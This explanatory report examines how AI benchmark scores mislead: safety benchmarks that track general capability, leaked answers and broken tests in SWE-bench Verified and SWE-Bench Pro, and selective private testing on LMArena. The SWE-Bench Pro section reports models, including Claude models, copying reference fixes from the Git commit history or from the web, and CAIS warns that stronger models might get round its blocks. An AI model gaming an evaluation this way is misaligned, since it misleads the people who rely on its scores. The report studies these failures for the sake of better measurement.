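This is weaker evidence than it looks that using a model as judge matters more than the concept being tested. All the model-judged benchmarks in this group test refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, does without a judge. The regression can therefore separate the two effects only through that benchmark and through the similarity of reasoning and comprehension scores, which may simply reflect general ability. The SG-Bench version does group with the other multiple-choice benchmarks, as a format effect would predict. But picking the safer of two options may be a different behaviour from refusing a request, so this grouping could also reflect a difference in concept.

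All nine main results held when Desai and colleagues replaced the judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the four benchmarks for which they had answers from both. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation on those benchmarks, but separating the effects of format and concept would require a fully crossed design, with the same refusal requests in several formats.

### Reasoning in a bias benchmark

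The clearest example of a misleading name is the accuracy score on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2021) tests for social biases along nine dimensions, such as race and gender, in American English. Half of the questions are ambiguous. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other half, called disambiguated, adds information that settles the question, such as that Maria lifts much heavier weights.

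A model can get the ambiguous question wrong because it associates strength with men, or because it reasons badly and picks a name at random. In the disambiguated half, as *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains, high accuracy indicates good comprehension, and low accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate bias. BBQ therefore also has a bias score, which *PakBBQ* (2025), a version adapted to Pakistan, gives as

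s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

for disambiguated questions. For ambiguous ones, the same quantity is multiplied by (1 − accuracy).

Two models could each correctly answer "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions. On the other 20, the first model picks the stereotyped person ten times and the other person ten times, while the second always picks the stereotyped person. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but their bias scores are 0.2 × 0 = 0 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so only the bias score distinguishes evenly split errors from errors that follow the stereotype.

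Burnell and colleagues had already found by factor analysis that BBQ accuracy depended more on a reasoning factor than on a bias factor. Desai and colleagues tested this with a "relabelling statistic", which is a benchmark's average absolute correlation with benchmarks of the proposed concept, minus its average absolute correlation with other benchmarks of its current concept. A positive value favours the new label. For moving BBQ accuracy from bias to reasoning, the statistic was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. As a control, they tried to move OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. All three values were between −0.62 and −0.52.

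The statistic is the difference between two correlations, so it doesn't show how strong either one is. Correlations of 0.45 with reasoning and 0.30 with bias give 0.15, and so do correlations of 0.20 and 0.05. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that one of them can get a positive value without correlating strongly with reasoning. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy measures bias poorly, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning well.

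DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a statistic of 0.14 for moving to knowledge (interval 0.05 to 0.24). It asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, race and other details, and gives a worse score when the predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore look more biased. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for BBQ because the researchers chose the hypothesis after seeing the same correlations they used to test it.

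Desai and colleagues checked 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026 and found that three reported BBQ accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who compares those scores could easily mistake better comprehension for less bias.

### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had earlier raised this concern about safety benchmarks in general. Its title means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a single capability score, then correlated it with safety benchmarks across 26 chat models. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

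| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering from the information given | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Saying that the answer is unknown | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
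| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability. The two halves of BBQ relate to capability in opposite ways, and the average accuracy that Desai and colleagues used mixes them.

The scoring rule alone can create such a relationship. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibration error, which compares only confidence with accuracy, is zero for both. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a form of calibration error.

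The figure of "around half" depends on which benchmarks Ren and colleagues include and how they classify them. They include GPQA because researchers use it in experiments on supervising very capable models, although it was designed as a science test. They also class WMDP as not prone to safetywashing because its correlation with capability is negative, but at −0.88 that correlation is as strong as the one for ETHICS.

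A strong correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark invalid either. Better models may repeat fewer misconceptions, and a valid test would then record the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink as models improve. Their argument is strongest against crediting safety work with gains that came from a larger model. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a benchmark of pure noise would have one too.

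Desai and colleagues' results support the general concern, but only weakly. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04. WMDP also has the problem that affected Fable 5's science scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of WMDP's 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so its score does not show whether the model withheld dangerous knowledge or lacked it.

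Later work on AI agents shows how unstable such correlations can be with few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks including R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Across seven models, the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge correlated at −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the share expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

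Wang and colleagues found that knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, correlated at 0.60 with success on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. After adjusting for knowledge, they found no link between success and any of three safety benchmarks. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations of around 0.62 or more, so moderate links remain possible. AgentHarm did correlate with a test of resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.72 after the same adjustment (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is some evidence of convergent validity for that narrower construct.

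They also found that a model could do well on R-Judge without judging anything. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Under balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the constant answer scores only 0.5.

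Other safety benchmarks have the same weakness when they test only one side of a behaviour. A model that always answers "unknown" gets full marks on BBQ's ambiguous questions, and one that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal benchmark. BBQ's disambiguated questions and the over-refusal benchmarks expose these strategies, but only if developers report those scores too.

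## Leaked answers and broken tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Models had seen some of the answers to two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and many of the tests that graded the models' code were faulty. These flaws make scores harder to interpret, though coding benchmarks ought to be easier to interpret than safety benchmarks because a program can run a model's code and check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was AI developers' standard measure of coding ability from 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created it, advised developers to stop reporting scores on it and to use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Five months later OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

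### From a GitHub issue to a test item

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each item starts with an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers have already resolved on GitHub, a site where software projects share their code. Their solution is in a pull request, which contains a proposed change to the code and tests for it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code.

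The grader then runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other passes on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This makes grading automatic, but the programmers wrote the tests to check their own solution and had no reason to allow for a different one. The choice of projects is also narrow. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 of the 2,294 items as coming from Django, a framework for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, an algebra package. These two well-known Python projects supply 54% of the items, so a score that people treat as a measure of software engineering ability depends heavily on them.

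OpenAI found that many SWE-bench items were unfair. Some tests required details missing from the issue, some issues were too vague, and some tests passed or failed depending on how the computer was set up. OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 items, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

### Flaws in the hardest tasks

In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

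In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the original solution that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created but the issue never mentions. A correct solution without a function of that name fails at the import.

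In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked behaviour the description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems with one function, but the task based on it describes only the last. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had various other flaws.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would pass the other 418 and score 83.6%. The best model at the time was about 13 tasks short of that, so progress may have slowed mainly because few passable tasks were left.

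The true ceiling could be higher or lower than the estimated 83.6%. It could be higher because some of the flawed tasks may be solvable. OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model could sometimes guess an unstated function name from the style of the surrounding code. It could be lower because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may be passable only because models had seen the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* independently estimates that 5% to 10% of the items contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

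Later models scored well above 84%. Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026. A score of 95.0% means passing 475 of the 500 tasks, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. It may have memorised the original fixes or been very good at guessing what the tests required, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged the tasks too strictly. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, that model's SWE-bench results held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks that looked memorised. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but the filter may have missed some memorised tasks.

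OpenAI chose 138 tasks that a model kept failing, which also limited what it could find. Such tasks can reveal tests that reject correct solutions but are less likely to reveal tests that accept wrong ones. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports that studies of the original SWE-bench found many of the latter, and that a significant share of passing solutions were incorrect or differed from the reference.

### How a contamination probe works

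OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of OpenAI's examples is a Django task whose tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, tests and reference fix (the original programmers' solution), and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each response contained beyond what was in the prompt. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference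 fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

A response is evidence of contamination to the extent that it would be unlikely from a model that had never seen the answer:

strength of evidence = P(response if exposed) / P(response if not exposed)

OpenAI's published examples vary a lot by this standard. In one, Gemini received only a task's ID and the benchmark's name, and responded with the exact change to a text pattern that Django uses to check usernames. Nothing in the ID suggests usernames, so Gemini is very unlikely to have produced the change by chance.

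GPT-5.2's example is weaker. The prompt included a hint that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the model responded with a check for a missing username or password. A competent programmer could guess most of this, though the password check is harder to guess.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy package. But the reference fix deleted that comment, so it was in the public code before the fix. A model could have learned it from the old code alone, which it would also receive during the test.

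Probes like these can show that a model has seen an answer, but not how much this raised its score. A model questioned persistently may recall a fix that it would not have used during the test, or fail to recall one that influenced its solution. OpenAI also did not say how many tasks were contaminated.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how many tasks showed signs of leakage. They split each issue into pieces, revealed them to a model one at a time, and had people judge whether it produced relevant details that it hadn't yet been told. Every model they tested showed clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks. This includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often work out from the issue. The figure was more than 18% when they counted only tasks where the model recalled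 parts of the actual fix or its tests.

Such counts are harder to interpret without a control group, because a model that is good at Python will reproduce some code by coincidence. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a controlled comparison by Liang and colleagues, who found that frontier models reproduce SWE-bench's reference fixes far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark.

### What exposure does to the score

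Exposure helps most on tasks with faulty tests, because the model may remember the detail the description left out. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a task were more likely to pass for this reason. Suppose two equally skilled models each pass 90% of the 418 other tasks, or about 376. One has never seen the answers and passes 4 of the 82 flawed tasks by luck. The other remembers enough to pass 49 of them. They would score 76% and 85%, so the benchmark would clearly separate them, but only because one had seen the answers.

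Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect of leaked answers by disguising the tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions consistently, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. In one example, a Django class called `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the model's changes back into the original names before grading.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
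|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. Models also took many more steps on the disguised tasks, mostly to find the relevant code. On one Django task, the model took 217 steps instead of 37, although it produced the same fix.

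One objection is that misleading names make code harder for anyone to understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks dating from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model could not have seen in training. It passed 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only about four points, or four to five tasks, and chance could easily hide that.

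The drop also combines the effects of memorizing particular fixes and of general familiarity with the project. Familiarity with Django's code would be useful to a company that uses Django, so it inflates the score only for someone who wants to know how the model would handle unfamiliar code.

### From 23% to 80% on SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid these problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public set contains 731 of them, from projects with licences such as the GPL, which Scale expected to deter AI developers from training on the code. Another 858 tasks come from similar projects but are unpublished, and 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. Experts also wrote a list of requirements for each task, with function names where necessary so models wouldn't have to guess them. The reference fixes are long, averaging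 107 lines across four files.

The best model at launch, GPT-5, passed 23.3% of the public tasks. The top score rose to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Some of this rise came from changes in how people ran the test. Scale Labs later listed GPT-5 at 41.8%, a gain of 18.5 points for the same model and almost a third of the total rise. In that table, most models had no cost limit and up to 250 turns, while others had a cost limit and 50 turns. The harness also affects scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with OpenAI's own coding software, Codex, than with a basic command line.

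In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks, or 219, were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

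The top score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so at least 75 of those passes, or 10 percentage points of the score, came from broken tasks.

One of OpenAI's categories of broken task, low-coverage tests, can let a model pass with an incomplete solution because the tests check too little of the requested feature. The other categories (overly strict tests, missing requirements, and prompts that point to the wrong behaviour) mostly make tasks harder to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

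The agent-assisted review found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4%. The table below assumes that the top model passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests, which leaves the fewest possible passes to explain.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
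| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes still unexplained | 26 | 36 |

On either count, the top model passed at least a few dozen tasks whose main fault should have made even a correct solution likely to fail. It may have guessed the missing details, since many programmers follow the same conventions, or it may have remembered the original fix or found a copy of it.

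### Fixes in the commit history

In May 2026 VentureBeat reported on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. The audit found that the test environments contained the full Git commit history, which records every change to a project. It also found that this history included the reference fix and that Claude models had looked it up.

CAIS confirmed the problem and published records of models exploiting it. Some models had searched the Git history, and others had looked online for the corrected code. CAIS replaced the history with a single entry and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find ways around these restrictions.

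With these protections in place, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex under CAIS's setup, three points below the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's figure of 53.4%. Copying therefore probably contributed little to the developers' reported scores for these two models, though the comparison is rough because the harnesses differed.

Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June because some models had copied solutions from the commit history. The Decoder reports that replacing it with DeepSWE raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Changing one of the index's three tests therefore decided the order of two leading products. The new order doesn't show how much of the difference was due to copying,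 because the two benchmarks also contain different tasks.

DeepSWE was in the index for four months. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, replaced it in October. FrontierCode's current version has 132 unpublished tasks and allows models to use the internet, as programmers do. A program and a judge model check what each model looked at, and a solution scores zero if the model looked up the original pull request.

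On its page for SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI describes the public set as contamination-resistant by design and doesn't respond to OpenAI's audit. That description has some support, because in February OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix. But the licences only discourage training on the code. They don't prevent faulty tests or stop a model from reading the history.

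### Measuring contamination with fresh tasks

Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. For each model,

old score − new score = inflation + difference in difficulty + chance

where inflation is the part of the old score that came from exposure. The method works only if the two tests are equally difficult.

The best-known example comes from Scale AI's own researchers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K, the set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote all 1,205 of its new problems. The researchers matched GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer.

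Zhang and colleagues then checked how well the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they considered too old to be contaminated, did about equally well on both sets.

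Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the GSM8K problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had also learned a good deal of arithmetic.

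The leading models showed almost no drop. Their developers may have been more careful, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected that model alone. A fresh test therefore measures how much exposure raised a score, while a probe detects exposure itself, so a model could fail the probe badly and still lose nothing on new problems.

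Matching the difficulty of two test sets is much harder for software. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on tasks from startups' private code. Scale Labs presents the private score as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. But nobody showed that the two sets were equally hard, so the gap could come from contamination, unfamiliar kinds of software, or both.

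*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that continually collects new tasks from GitHub. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks in monthly batches from after models' training cutoffs. Those models are very unlikely to have learned the fixes in training, but newer models with later cutoffs may have.

The monthly batches differ in difficulty, and the test conditions also change. AI-Radar reported a score of 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 48 tasks from January 2026, with a standard error of about 7 points. In the next update, which AI Productivity covered, the same model scored 65.3%. That update included tasks from January and February, replaced the 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text, and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. The reference page *SWE-bench* lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so its apparent drop on fresh tasks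 is 29.1 or 15.5 points, depending on the update, and neither figure is a usable estimate of contamination.

Comparing models avoids part of this problem. Suppose models A and B both score 80% on the old benchmark, but A scores 60% on a fresh batch and B scores 50%. The difference in difficulty affects both, so B's extra ten-point drop suggests it benefited more from exposure. The comparison can't detect exposure if every developer trained on the same leaked fixes. It also needs a large batch, because a ten-point difference is well within the noise for 48 tasks.

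SWE-rebench also takes its tests from pull requests, so they can have the same faults. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write benchmarks from scratch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* follows this approach with 100 original tasks, 76 of them private, and a check for overlap with 93 public datasets. The paper also describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks with tests that people wrote specifically for grading. The main requirement is expert time, which also limits how often anyone can replace the tasks.

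### Audit trails and competing auditors

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with the results of any manual review, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a separate score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. OpenAI's audits don't meet this standard because OpenAI published the totals but not its verdict on each task.

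With those verdicts, anyone could check which flawed tasks Claude Fable 5 passed and look for signs that it remembered the fixes. They could also recalculate scores without the flawed tasks. If the model that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified passed none of the 82 flawed tasks, it passed about 97% of the rest. Fable 5 would score between 94% and 100% on those remaining tasks. A corrected SWE-bench Verified would be fairer but close to saturated.

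One objection is that publishing hidden requirements helps developers meet them. This matters little if scorers drop the faulty tasks, but it is a problem for private benchmarks, because details that help outsiders check a benchmark can also leak its contents. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover private benchmarks too, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI did not say how it chose or checked the tasks. An outside auditor with access to them could reduce the need to trust OpenAI, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

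Disclosure also does little if nobody acts on it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but still reported the score with a note beside it, and that Anthropic had reported Claude Opus 4.7's score with a similar footnote.

OpenAI also competes on the benchmarks it audits, and in February it reviewed tasks that its own model had trouble with. Choosing tasks this way can favor the auditor's model. Suppose models A and B each pass 80 of 100 tasks, each fails 20 that the other passes, and half of each model's 20 failed tasks are faulty. If A's developer audits only A's failures and removes the ten faulty tasks, A's score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, while B's falls to 70 out of 90, or 78%. Auditing both models' failures would have left them tied.

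OpenAI did not recalculate anyone's scores, so this bias did not affect a ranking. But a competitor can also choose which benchmark to audit and when to publish. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that the July audit appeared as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Datacurve had a similar conflict of interest when it exposed the copying on SWE-Bench Pro while promoting DeepSWE.

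These conflicts are a reason to check the findings, and some of the findings have held up. CAIS confirmed that models could find fixes in the history, and anyone can run the pylint tests and see that they require `get_annotation`. The February audit also criticised a benchmark that OpenAI had created and reported evidence against OpenAI's own model. The overall rates of 59.4% and about 30% are harder to verify without the verdicts on individual tasks.

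Choosing tasks at random would remove the auditor's influence over which ones to review. If 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, a random sample of 138 tasks would estimate that share with a standard error of about three percentage points. The sample would also include tasks that models pass, so reviewers could find tests that accept wrong solutions.

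## Private testing and selective reporting on LMArena

Developers can also raise a published score by testing many versions of a model in private and reporting only the best. The best-documented case comes from LMArena, a website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. University researchers launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and the company that now runs it has called it Arena since early 2026. Users keep writing new prompts and there is no answer key to leak, so contamination matters less than on a coding benchmark.

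### How votes become ratings

LMArena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the curve of the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test item. LMArena's software calculates the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. It can compare two models that have never been paired in a vote, as long as shared opponents connect them.

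Ignoring ties, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64.0%. From direct votes between two models, detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power would take about 9,500 votes, while a 100-point gap would take only about 100. For a model that faces equally strong opponents with well-known ratings,

standard error of the rating ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

so about 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10 points. Because neighbouring models are often too close to separate, Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, meaning the best and worst positions that fit the confidence intervals.

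### Unreleased models under code names

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. LMArena's published data leaves out tests of unreleased models, so the team looked for them with software that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves.

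Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, models whose responses named Meta as their developer appeared on LMArena under 27 code names, such as "spider" and "polus". Google had 10 private models and Amazon had 7. Another 16 from Meta appeared on LMArena's leaderboard for models that read images.

These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developer, and 14 private models gave no usable answer. The period covered the run-up to a Meta release, so Meta may not be unusual over a whole year. The paper discloses that several members of the team work at Cohere, a competing developer.

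Developers could see the result of each private test and did not have to publish it. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was available.

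### The best of 27

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each rated with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest rating. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating will be about 20 points too high. That error would raise the predicted win rate against an equally good opponent from 50% to 52.9%.

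| Variants tested | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, a limit of three variants, which would still allow a gain of 8 points.

The gain is smaller if the variants' errors are correlated, for instance because they all faced the same opponents, whose ratings were slightly wrong. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the 20-point gain shrinks to 20 × √(1 − ρ), or about 14 points when ρ is 0.5.

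Variants can also differ in how much voters actually like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the best published rating will be about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that gap is luck, and the other half is a real difference that would remain in a new test.

New votes after release reduce or remove the part of the score that came from luck. If the developer's chosen variant had 1,200 private votes and then gets 2,000 new ones, pooling the votes reduces an expected bias of 20 points to 20 × 1,200/3,200 = 7.5. Discarding the private votes reduces it to zero. LMArena makes much the same argument. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. The simple formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

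Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. To produce these gains, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena objects that the spread was an arbitrary choice. With typical numbers of votes, chance accounts for only a small part of such a spread, so most of the gain would come from finding a variant that voters actually prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

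The team also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena. They received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a developer can exploit chance differences like this by publishing only the higher rating. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart, or about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that gap is probably real.

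### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The version on LMArena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one Meta had released.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and promised to change its rules.

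This problem is separate from the role of luck in picking the best of 27 variants. Even if Meta had tested only one variant and collected a million votes, the rating would have been for a model that customers could not use.

### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives a developer a real user's prompt, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. This is partly because LMArena showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, the most-shown models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

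LMArena also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models, citing its own figure of 40.9%. The gap is mostly because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to almost 39%.

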